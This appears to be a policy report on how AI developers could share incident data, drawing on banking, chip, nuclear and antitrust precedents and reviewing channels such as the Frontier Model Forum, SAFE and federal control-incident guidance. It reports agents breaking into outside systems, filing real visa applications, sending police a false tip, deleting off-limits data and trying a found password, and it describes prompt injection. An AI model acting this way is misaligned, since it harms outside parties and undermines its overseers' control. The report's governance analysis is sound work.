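Banks also had a regulatory use for the pooled data. International banking rules require them to hold capital against operational losses, and ORX's *Operational risk loss data exchange* lists capital calculation among the uses of its data. No regulator asks AI developers for a similar calculation, so a pool would probably be worth less to them than to banks.

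### Chip sales

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) is a closer model for compute totals. Its 50 members all design chips and sell them under their own names. In WSTS's *Membership Application*, a company commits to supplying revenue data on time and paying an annual fee. According to WSTS, a member that submits on time gets a consolidated report covering more than 150 products in four regions.

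WSTS never sees a member's revenue. WSTS's *Information Management* explains that outside agents, working to the standards of certified public accountants, add up the figures for each region. A worldwide agent then combines the regions and adds estimates for companies that don't take part, so WSTS can still describe the whole market. An AI aggregator could do the same if a developer left, but that part of the total would be only as accurate as outsiders' guesses.

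SEMI, an association for companies that supply chip makers with equipment and materials, offers similar terms. Most of its data programmes cover over 80% of the industry, according to SEMI's *Data Collection Programs*. In a related programme, an accounting firm compiled the figures in ESD Alliance's *Market Statistics Service 2018 Summary Report*, on chip-design software, "without audit" and took no responsibility for their accuracy.

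That may be tolerable for chip sales, because listed companies publish their total revenue and a wildly false return would not match it. AI developers do not publish their chip-hours, so an aggregator that copied WSTS would need the audits as well.

WSTS members also submit forecasts of the market for the next four years, and their marketing experts agree on a joint forecast at a meeting. WSTS forbids participants to discuss future prices, inventories or the balance of supply and demand, and briefs them on the ban. An AI aggregator would do better not to forecast, because if five developers discussed how much compute the industry would use next year, they could hardly avoid revealing their own plans.

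### Ratings and insurance in nuclear power

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its board consists of utilities' chief executives. Members' dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Members send operating data every month and report events such as equipment failures. They must file an initial report on the most urgent events within six business days of discovery, and a full report on routine ones within 90 days. The data took a long time to become comparable. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that all the plants INPO covers, including foreign ones, had reported the same data only since about 2023.

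Unlike ORX and WSTS, INPO inspects its members' plants. Inspectors, including staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and watch its operators handle simulated emergencies. They score the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and give the result to the utility's chief executive. In return, members can compare their plants with others, borrow experts and read INPO's warnings, some of which contain recommendations they must follow.

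The scores create peer pressure. Around 2010, INPO's president read out every plant's grade at a private annual meeting of the chief executives, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain why. If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO can go to its board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership.

A bad score can also cost money. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), members have authorised INPO to give its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures essentially all the property of US nuclear utilities. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

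INPO's members probably get good value. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. If the roughly 95 US reactors paid INPO's whole budget, each would pay about $1.2 million a year. Preventing one shutdown per reactor every eight or nine years would cover the cost. Camacho also cites MIT research from 1998 that credited INPO with reducing unexpected shutdowns, although the estimate came from a model.

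Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but newer companies have been slower to join. In April 2026, only one of the nine start-ups in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. AI developers resemble these start-ups more than they resemble the utilities, because they compete hard, guard their designs and have no insurer they all depend on.

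INPO's firewall is also weaker than aviation's. INPO gives the NRC some of its operating data, and if a utility has broken a federal rule without reporting it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. But INPO treats data on power markets as private, and it expects members not to use INPO information for competitive advantage.

### Members who take and do not give

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which circulates warnings about cyberattacks. The US government began encouraging them in 1998. Sharing is generally voluntary, so a bank that pays its dues can read every warning without ever sending one.

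It is hard to say how many members receive information without sending any, because the centres seldom publish contributions by member. Some evidence comes from the federal government's Automated Indicator Sharing service, which also allows this. The homeland security department's inspector general found that only a handful of the service's more than 200 non-federal participants sent any indicators in 2018. Free-riding explains only part of this, since a small company may have no analysts and nothing new to report, and some participants joined to pass the government's warnings to others.

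The Cyber Threat Alliance is stricter, scoring what its members submit and requiring a minimum contribution. Its members can meet a quota because they are security companies that collect intelligence about attacks every day. Under a quota for AI incidents, a developer with few serious failures would have to submit trivial ones. An aggregator could instead require every member to show how it searched its logs, even if it found nothing.

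Withholding warnings from firms that refuse to join can also hurt other people. Suppose the aggregator learned that agents could escape from a widely used test environment, and one of those firms was using it. If the aggregator warned only its members, an agent could escape from that firm's tests and harm people who had no say in its refusal. The aggregator should therefore send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve detailed analysis, benchmarks and practical help as rewards for members.

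### How shared data helps rivals coordinate

Suppose two firms keep their prices high and each earns $10m a month. Either could cut its price and earn $25m a month until the other noticed. After that, they would compete for a year and earn $4m a month each.

If the other firm notices after one month, a firm that cuts its price gains $15m and then loses $72m, so neither firm cuts its price. If the other firm takes six months to notice, the firm that cuts its price gains $90m and still loses $72m, so the cut is profitable. A monthly exchange of each firm's prices or sales would therefore help keep prices high, even if the firms never discussed them, but an exchange of data more than about five months old would not.

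Quantities can be as revealing as prices. In 1992 the European Commission banned a data exchange among eight tractor makers that supplied almost nine-tenths of the UK market. They shared sales figures rather than prices, but in enough detail to show each firm's sales in small areas. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 1998. The chip-hours an AI developer uses to serve customers are a measure of its output. If the two largest developers could watch each other's figures, each might feel safer holding back capacity to keep prices up.

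Exchanging data can also help customers, because a firm that learns it is wasteful can cut its costs and perhaps its prices. US courts therefore weigh the harm an exchange does against its benefits, whereas they treat agreements to fix prices as automatically illegal.

### The US safety zone and its withdrawal

From the 1990s, the US antitrust agencies told health-care providers which exchanges of price and cost data they would not normally challenge. An exchange fell within this safety zone if:

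- a third party ran it;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five providers contributed to each published statistic;
- no provider accounted for more than 25% of a statistic;
- nobody could identify one provider's figures from the results.

Companies in other industries often followed the same conditions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026). The 25% limit is what statisticians call a dominance rule, but it is much stricter than the ones in their manuals.

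The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed later that year. Doha Mekki, a senior Justice Department official, called it "outdated". One concern was that modern software can extract useful information about competitors from old or combined data. Companies no longer had official numbers to use when designing data exchanges, but the withdrawal didn't make anything illegal, because the zone was only a promise about enforcement.

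### Three American cases

In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee accused 14 oil and petrochemical companies of holding down salaries by exchanging pay data. The companies had used a consultant to compile the data, but that did not protect them. A federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that the exchange itself was illegal, even without an agreement on salaries.

The court considered how concentrated the market was and what the companies had shared. According to the complaint, the companies shared current pay and future salary budgets, some figures combined data from as few as three companies, and employees could not see the data. The companies' representatives also met to discuss the results. The court did not decide whether the companies had broken the law, but lawyers still use the factors it listed.

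Agri Stats ran a data exchange for chicken, pork and turkey processors. It collected data on prices, output and costs directly from their accounting systems and shared it with them in detailed reports and at meetings, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant*. Restaurants and grocery chains could not buy the reports. The Justice Department sued in 2023, alleging that the exchange helped processors raise prices. A department official called it a "significant red flag" to share data with competitors while refusing it to the rest of the market.

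The two sides reached a proposed settlement on 7 May 2026, subject to a judge's approval. Its terms would require Agri Stats to:

- report sales data only in combined form, without ranking or identifying contributors;
- stop reporting production, costs and labour for individual companies or plants;
- use data at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days if they reflect production decisions;
- sell its reports to US meat buyers on reasonable terms;
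- work under a court-appointed monitor for seven years.

Agri Stats settled without admitting wrongdoing. Its president told AP (*Trump administration settles meatpacking antitrust case*, 2026) that the company had made chicken production more efficient and would help make chicken more affordable. He could be right about efficiency even if the reports also helped processors keep prices up. There was no trial, so no court weighed any efficiency gains against any effect on prices.

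Private lawsuits added to the pressure. In August, chicken consumers asked a court to approve their own settlement with Agri Stats, which would also end some of its market forecasts (Martin, *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms*, 2026). In November, a federal judge approved settlements worth about $90 million in a case involving six turkey producers (PYMNTS, *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements*, 2026). Firms that contribute to an exchange can have to pay, as well as the company running it.

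The third case concerned RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The government said RealPage used confidential data from competing landlords to make its recommendations. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the software company is the hub, the landlords are the spokes, and an agreement among the landlords is the rim.

When RealPage settled in November 2025, it agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data in real time, to train its models only on older data, and not to use geographic areas smaller than a state, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Settlement With Agri Stats And Recent Speech Signal Heightened Scrutiny*. The Justice Department set the minimum age for training data at 12 months. Daniel Glad, a department official, later warned in a speech that competitors who knowingly share confidential data to set prices could face criminal charges. An AI aggregator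 should therefore never recommend prices or output levels.

### The European approach

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements, which are agreements between competitors, contain no safety zone for exchanging information. They treat some exchanges, such as telling a competitor about future prices or production plans, as illegal without proof of any effect. The legality of other exchanges depends on factors similar to those in *Todd*: how sensitive, detailed and old the data are, how often firms share them, who can see them and how concentrated the market is.

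The age at which data become safe to share depends on the industry, for example on how long contracts last and how often prices change. This makes more sense than setting one age for every industry. A broiler chicken reaches market in about seven weeks, so 90 days covers nearly two generations of birds, whereas an AI developer may plan a data centre years ahead.

The guidelines suggest that firms can reduce the risk by using an independent third party that passes on only combined data. But the third party can be liable too. In 2015 the EU's highest court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had helped organise cartels even though it did not sell the products involved.

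### Testing two AI releases

Here are two hypothetical releases. In the first, an aggregator totals five developers' compute each quarter, divided into automated experiments, other research and serving customers. It makes the totals public four months after the quarter ends. In the second, it publishes a short notice whenever it learns of a new kind of failure and how to prevent it, without naming the firm.

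| Test | Compute totals | Incident lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Third party runs it | Yes | Yes |
| More than three months old | Yes | Often not, because a warning may be urgent |
| At least five contributors | Yes, until one leaves | No, a lesson may come from one firm |
| No contributor above 25% | No | Not applicable, as there is no statistic |
| Customers can see it | Yes | Yes |
| No prices or future plans | None, but it reveals current output | None, if the aggregator edits carefully |

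The compute totals in the earlier example fail the old 25% test. Firm A had 40% of all the units and 75% of those used for automated experiments, so even the overall total, which passed the p% rule, would have fallen outside the safety zone. New members would have to add as many units as the other four firms have now to bring A's share of the overall total down to 25%.

A four-month delay may also be too short. If A doubles its chips every year, its figure from four months ago is only about 21% below its current one, and a competitor that knows the growth rate can correct for the difference. Waiting a year would make the totals safer but less useful to policymakers.

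Releasing the totals to everyone addresses the complaint against Agri Stats, because customers would know as much as competitors. The total for automated experiments would still be unsafe.

The legal risk also depends on how firms use the totals. If developers agreed to cap their training compute for safety and used the totals to detect violations, a court could treat the cap as an agreement to limit output or innovation. In a 1978 case about engineers who refused to compete on price, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was a danger to public safety.

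The incident lessons fail more of the old tests but carry much less risk, because those tests were designed for prices and costs. Competitors learn nothing about prices, output or plans from a notice that agents may use a live website when a practice copy fails to load. The US agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Congress exempted such sharing the following year. The same reasoning applies to AI incidents, though many of them are not cyber threats.

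A root-cause analysis could still cause trouble under competition law if careless editing left in that the firm has delayed its next model by two months, or that the fix will raise the cost of each query by 5%. The aggregator should delete such details. It should also leave each developer to decide for itself how to respond to a lesson. If members agreed to stop buying from a supplier whose software had failed, for instance, the supplier could accuse them of a boycott.

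### Rewards that reveal nothing about rivals

Publishing everything removes the legal problem of exclusive access, but also the main reward for contributing. Benchmarks can't replace that reward for a group of five developers because they would reveal individual firms' figures, although ORX's members like them and the Agri Stats settlement still allows quartiles. If Firms A to E have 400, 300, 150, 100 and 50 units, the median is C's exact figure and, by a common method, the quartiles are B's and D's.

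Other rewards carry no information about competitors. The aggregator could help a member work out why its agent failed, test the fix, or tell the member privately that it had misclassified some jobs. Members could help set the definitions, as at WSTS, where only members decide what the reports contain. An insurer could also offer a discount to firms that pass the aggregator's audit, which would copy one of INPO's strongest incentives. The insurer would only need to know that the firm had passed.

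A careful scheme could probably share incident lessons with firms without legal trouble. It is less clear that it could safely share compute totals. The Agri Stats and RealPage settlements bind only those companies, and neither involved anything like chip-hours. It is unclear whether a US court would treat research compute as commercially sensitive, how old the data would have to be, or how many contributors a total would need in an industry with two dominant firms.

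An aggregator could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned activity. The request should describe the exact data fields, the delay and the disclosure rules, and the aggregator should ask again before changing any of them. The department can change its mind, and private plaintiffs can still sue and recover three times their losses. Developers that want more legal certainty about sharing compute totals would need an exemption from Congress.

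## Reporting AI incidents in practice

By late 2026, a US AI developer that wanted to share lessons from an incident could tell its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum or send a report to two federal agencies. A third channel, called SAFE, was still a draft. All three are recent. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute reviewed leading developers and found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic and Google had made some promises about informing governments, but these covered model capabilities rather than incidents.

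*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed that Congress create a confidential, voluntary hub for reporting AI incidents, probably at NIST and modelled partly on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. A company could reveal its name only to the hub's staff. Companies that let the staff share redacted versions of their reports would get earlier or fuller access to other companies' reports. The estimated cost was $10–25 million a year.

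The proposal would place the hub at NIST because NIST sets standards and, much like NASA, does not punish anyone. But it also suggested that the hub's staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to "minimize retribution". A developer's lawyers would probably advise against reporting on those terms. Congress has not created the hub, so developers' current reporting channels rely on contracts and promises.

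### An agreement among competitors

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Six companies have taken part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026, what they share has to concern one of three things:

- flaws in models, such as a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards;
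- threats, such as a group that is trying to break into a developer's systems and tamper with a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computers or acting autonomously.

A company that receives information may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, it could add a rival's jailbreak to its own tests but could not mention the jailbreak in a sales pitch.

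These categories suit knowledge about models better than accounts of events. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models fits them exactly. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would fit as evidence of a dangerous capability. The agent that deleted a dataset to free up disk space hardly fits, because the incident involved no attacker and no unusual skill, although another developer could learn from it.

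The agreement also differs from an aggregator in that members share information so that other members can act on it. The brief does not say whether recipients learn which company the information came from. The forum says it designed the legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It hopes to bring in more developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

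There is little public evidence of how much companies use the agreement. The Future of Life Institute called the details "unclear" in 2025. The forum's brief reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies in the first year, but gives no examples and no count of what they shared. Members should have had plenty to share in the summer of 2026. The four developers that TechRadar lists as disclosing unauthorised actions by their agents between July and October (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) all belong to the pilot. Yet it was OpenAI's public disclosure that led Anthropic to search its own test records. OpenAI may also have warned the other members privately, which outsiders would not normally see.

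### SAFE, an exchange still in draft

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would be closer to an aggregator. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the plan on 4 August 2026 and asked for comments. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* says Nvidia, Red Hat, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face helped write the draft. All five belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which was a week old and had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

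Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three kinds of incident that members would agree to report: an AI system getting into someone else's system without permission, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. Members could also report near misses in confidence.

Suppose a member's agent copies customer records from another company's server. The deadlines, as Cybersecurity Dive describes them, would be:

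- 72 hours to notify customers of a "credible" exposure of data;
- four business days to report the incident to the exchange;
- 30 days to publish a preliminary report, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints".

If the deadlines ran from discovery, Anthropic would roughly have met them in July, when it took at most three days to notify the victims it could reach and at most six to notify the public. But such deadlines would not have shortened the months it took Anthropic to notice the break-ins.

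The 30-day rule makes SAFE much less secret than aviation's system. The exchange could keep the raw report confidential, but the company would have to publish its own account. This partly addresses the complaint that confidential reporting keeps information from the public. It also gives companies a reason to avoid the scheme or to invoke the exception for legal constraints, which a company that expects a lawsuit could use in most important cases.

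Staff would analyse the reports, tell affected organisations and turn repeated failures into guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the exchange might publish tests, detection rules and reference configurations that other companies could run directly. Its governing body would represent different parts of the AI industry, and no single vendor could control the findings. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". They could still hear discussions without having a vote, so the exchange would have to decide whether officials may see reports that name a company.

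SAFE offers no legal immunity. It is meant to focus on learning rather than blame, but members would keep their existing legal, contractual and regulatory duties, which a private foundation cannot change. The 2015 cybersecurity act might protect some reports of break-ins. In all other cases, a member would have four business days to write an account of its own failure, which a plaintiff could later subpoena.

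Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that he thinks the industry needs something like SAFE anyway, because there may be nothing to patch when an agent uses access it should not have had. When software has a flaw, its maker can issue a patch and publish a number that identifies the flaw. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because "an agent that probes a boundary and fails never gets published".

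The developers with the most relevant near misses may not take part. OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance. In early September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments.

### What the US government counts as an incident

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order now directs US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and in documents not governed by statute. The new term covers the same systems and does not imply that they are more intelligent than people.

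On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used it in the title of ten voluntary "key practices" for developers that train and test advanced agents. As the National Law Review explains, the agencies define two kinds of event:

- In an **SI control incident**, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or the measures that let people oversee it.
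- An **SI control near miss** falls short of that but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

Neither definition requires anyone to suffer harm. An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, whereas a control incident originates from the AI system, and one event can be both. The agencies also give examples that don't involve hacking, such as an agent that moves machinery or makes a payment without authorisation.

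An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take it. For example, an agent might read a web page where someone has hidden the words "email your files to this address", and obey them. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The agencies treat the hidden words as an instruction, so they don't count this as a control incident, however much damage follows.

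| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes | Their task was a test, and nobody told them to attack an outside company |
| Anthropic's model filed real visa applications when a practice form failed to load | Very probably | Its task was to use the practice form |
| An agent deleted a dataset that was off limits | Depends | It broke an explicit limit, but a firm might not call a file restored from backup "significant" |
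| Anthropic's model sent police a false tip | Arguable | Anthropic had told it to make up tasks on web pages and carry them out |
| An agent obeyed hidden text on a web page | No | An adversary gave the instruction |

Hoefer thinks the agencies carefully distinguished models that somebody tricks from models that cross a boundary unprompted, because these are different problems even if they produce similar headlines. The two problems also need different fixes. A developer can filter hidden instructions out of web pages, but a filter will not stop an agent that searches for a password on its own.

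The TechRadar article argues that the exclusion leaves a blind spot. According to the article, about half of the incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and a company whose records have leaked gains nothing from learning that the agent had been tricked. Developers also often cannot tell at first whether a prompt injection occurred, and they have a motive to find one, since that shifts the blame and takes the event out of the category. An aggregator would do better to accept reports of incidents with or without prompt injection and record the cause in a field that the developer can correct later.

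The agencies ask developers to first notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it only passed through on the way to its target. Developers are then asked to meet their legal reporting duties, and finally to voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The agencies want these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why. According to The Vanguard USA, they also want developers to share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

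Neither NIST nor the NSA regulates AI companies, so they are better recipients for incident reports than a prosecutor. But voluntary guidance cannot assure companies that an enforcement agency will not use their reports, an assurance the FAA's regulation gives pilots. A National Law Review article written by lawyers notes that the guidance does not address privilege, and advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. That may protect the analysis from disclosure in court, but it also tends to make the writing cautious.

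The practices would help with auditing, although the agencies did not write them for an aggregator. Developers should keep tamper-evident logs, preserve the model as it was at the time of the incident, and record the actions that their controls blocked as well as those that succeeded. They should also have people verify the key facts, and use a model from a different family than the one under investigation to cross-check them. A developer that did all this could answer most of an aggregator's questions, but the same records would also be useful to anyone who sued it.

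NIST plans more work on incident reporting but has set no deadlines. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* says that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted common formats for AI incident reports, which would avoid the trouble that hospitals had with their own incident reports. According to MeriTalk, NIST also intends to set up a community for organisations to exchange lessons, and may add a section on misuse and malfunctions to its general incident guidance.

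### The White House wants to know at once

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says the task force will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and will report to the president within 120 days, by the start of February 2027.

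The task force made its first demand sooner, after Anthropic told the White House about the visa applications and other incidents. It said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. That article, which summarizes other outlets' reporting, mentions no penalty and no way of checking compliance. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process for developers to report to the government.

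In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says that people want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. He also wants companies to be "candid and comprehensive" with officials, which may be hard to combine with policing them. Pilots faced much the same combination of policing and requests for candor in early 1975, and by one account sent the FAA nothing for six months.

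The task force's membership makes this worse because one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate and sue AI companies. A developer that told the task force about an internal failure would be informing a possible legal opponent. Michael's process could reduce the problem by sending reports to people who have no enforcement role and limiting what they may pass on, but the task force has not announced any such rule.

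"Immediately" also needs a definition. In the first hour, a developer may know only that an agent contacted an unfamiliar address. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if the form is written as if the company already knows the cause. Asking for the bare facts at once and the analysis weeks later would avoid this.

### What the law already requires

Developers also have legal duties to report, which differ in what they cover and how fast a report is due.

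| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
| What developers report | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same as in California | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious security breaches |
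| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

California's law has some features of an aggregator. Developers report under their own names, the state's public-records law does not apply to the reports, and from 2027 the emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year. But the law defines an incident so narrowly that the first summary may contain few or none. The break-ins of summer 2026 injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, so most of them probably don't meet the definition. If a summary contained a single incident in which a model deceived its developer, readers would soon try to guess whose model it was.

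The EU's definition is wider. Developers that sign the code also take on some duties that a voluntary scheme could copy. They have to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems, which can help them find incidents they would not otherwise have noticed. They also have to keep the records for at least five years.

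Further US rules are pending. CISA's rule would require critical infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it was still awaiting White House approval on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). A Senate bill would set the same deadline for large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Both concern security incidents, so they might not cover a case where an agent filed false forms without hacking anything.

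None of these laws imposes a general duty on developers to report near misses, so developers can report most of them voluntarily. Most near-miss reports therefore avoid the problem hospitals had in Kentucky, where courts refused to protect information that the state already required.

### The voluntary channels side by side

| Part of a scheme | Frontier Model Forum agreement | SAFE, as drafted | Reports under the key practices |
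|---|---|---|---|
| Independent custodian | No, the forum belongs to the companies that share | Planned, with no vendor in control | Two government agencies that do not regulate AI |
| De-identification | No public rules | Confidential reports, though companies publish their own accounts | No rules announced |
| Legal immunity | None, but a contract limits how members use the information | None | None |
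| Audit of reports | None announced | None announced | None, though developers should hire outside auditors to test their controls |
| Return to members | Other members' information | Analysis and shared defences | None promised |
| Publication | General statements about results | Preliminary reports within 30 days, and guidance | Left to the developer |
| Known use | The forum reports improvements but gives no figures | None, as it was still a draft in September | No published reports |

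The rows on immunity and audit are the emptiest, and they are connected because a company is unlikely to let an auditor search its logs for unreported incidents if the findings could be used in court. Congress could provide immunity, but no statute supports any of the three channels. An audit needs only a contract, so the forum or SAFE could add audits without waiting for Congress. They could perhaps start with near misses, which expose a company to fewer lawsuits.

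### One near miss on a form

Suppose Firm C is testing an unreleased model as a coding agent by having it repair a faulty program on a practice system. The agent finds a working password for a payment company's live database in a configuration file, where an engineer had copied it by mistake. It tries to log in, but the network blocks the attempt because agents are allowed to contact only a short list of addresses. A monitor flags the run six hours later. Nobody outside Firm C has lost anything, and the payment company has not noticed the attempt.

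Under the agencies' definitions this is a control near miss. No mandatory law in the earlier table would cover it. Firm C decides to report it to an aggregator, and its safety team fills in the form.

| Field | What Firm C enters | Helps analysis? | Identifies the firm? | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | An engineer's name and number | Only for questions | Yes | Nothing |
| Type of event | Control near miss | Yes | No | The same |
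| Model | Its internal code name | A little | Yes | "An advanced coding agent" |
| Task | Repair a payment program offline | Yes | Perhaps | "A coding task" |
| What the agent did | Found a password and tried to log in | Yes | No | The same |
| Adversary's instructions | None found | Yes | No | The same |
| What stopped it | The network's list of allowed addresses | Yes | No | The same |
| How often | 3 of 500 runs | Yes | Perhaps | "Under 1% of runs" |
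| Dates | Event and discovery on 10 November, report on 13 November | Yes | Perhaps | "Late 2026" |
| Outside parties | The payment company, by name | Shows whom to warn | Yes | "A live outside system" |
| Cause and fix | A real password in a test file; passwords now expire after an hour | Yes | No | The same |
| Evidence | Logs of the three runs | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The fields most useful to other developers reveal the least about the firm that reported the incident. Another developer needs to know that the agent tried a password it had come across, why the password was there and what stopped the agent, but not the name of the model or the payment company. The number of runs and the dates are useful too, but harder to handle. The aggregator needs exact figures to calculate rates and spot clusters, but a reader who knows that Firm C was testing a model that week could use them to link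 the report to the firm. The aggregator can keep the exact values and publish approximate ones.

The aggregator's analyst can follow up by phone to get details the form leaves out, such as whether the agent searched for the password or came across it while reading the file for another reason. If it searched, telling engineers to tidy their files will not be enough. The analyst might also ask whether the payment company has replaced the password, because otherwise an agent without the same network limits could still use it.

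The eventual notice could be two sentences long: "Agents may try any working password they find in a test environment. Search for real passwords before the test, and block outside addresses in case you miss one." It would reveal nothing about Firm C even if Firm C were the only member to report the failure.

Existing forms ask for very different amounts of information. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. One of OpenAI's forms had four required fields, while CISA's had 18 to 20, and a form from MITRE had 53 fields in total. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. The researchers also consulted 49 experts and found that people who report flaws want a short form, but the people who receive the reports want enough detail to act on.

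Longpre and colleagues' own form has six required fields and shows others only if earlier answers make them relevant. An aggregator's form could do the same, skipping the questions about injuries and damage for Firm C, which answered that nobody outside the firm had been harmed. But the forms that Longpre and colleagues studied mostly serve outsiders who have found a flaw in someone else's system. A company reporting its own failure knows far more of the answers and has more reasons to leave optional fields blank. The aggregator should therefore require the cause and the fix, though it can let the firm add them later.

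### Is voluntary reporting enough?

Hoefer reports that GovAI, an AI governance research group, recommends that reporting regimes cover near misses and that their designers find ways to encourage candid, early reports.

An early report can prevent incidents at other developers. Suppose a fault in a shared test set-up leads to one attempted break-out in every 1,000 runs, and four other developers each do 500 runs a week with it. Together they will have about two attempts a week until somebody warns them. If the developer that found the fault waits five weeks to finish its investigation instead of sending a short note after one, the others will have about eight more attempts, and a control may fail in one of them.

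Companies delay reporting because early reports are often wrong, and a wrong statement to the government can look like a lie in court. A scheme could encourage early reports by labelling them provisional and letting firms correct them without penalty within 30 days, for example. Candour is harder to obtain because it depends mostly on legal protection, which GovAI's recommendation cannot provide unless legislators act.

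The task force's leaders doubt that companies will report enough voluntarily. Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. Scott Kupor, the vice chair, said in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He suggested that outside auditors could report to companies' boards, while the government kept the power to check and enforce. The case for mandatory reporting is strongest for serious failures that stay inside a firm, because the earlier decision rule suggests that firms will often hide them.

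The Frontier Model Forum accepts a role for formal incident reporting but argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better. It says a broad mandate could overwhelm officials with trivial reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a duty to report. The forum's members are the companies that a mandate would bind, so they have an interest in a narrow one. Still, the argument has some merit for near misses. A law can define a death or a break-in fairly precisely, but two honest engineers could disagree about whether a blocked login created a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, and it would be unfair to fine a company for getting that judgment wrong.

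Much of the disagreement depends on why reports are missing. A legal duty with penalties should produce more reports if companies know about incidents and keep quiet, but it will produce very few if they have not noticed the incidents. The 2026 cases suggest that both happen, but that detecting an incident often took longer than disclosing it. A mandate would therefore work better if it also required developers to search their logs and specified how much to search.

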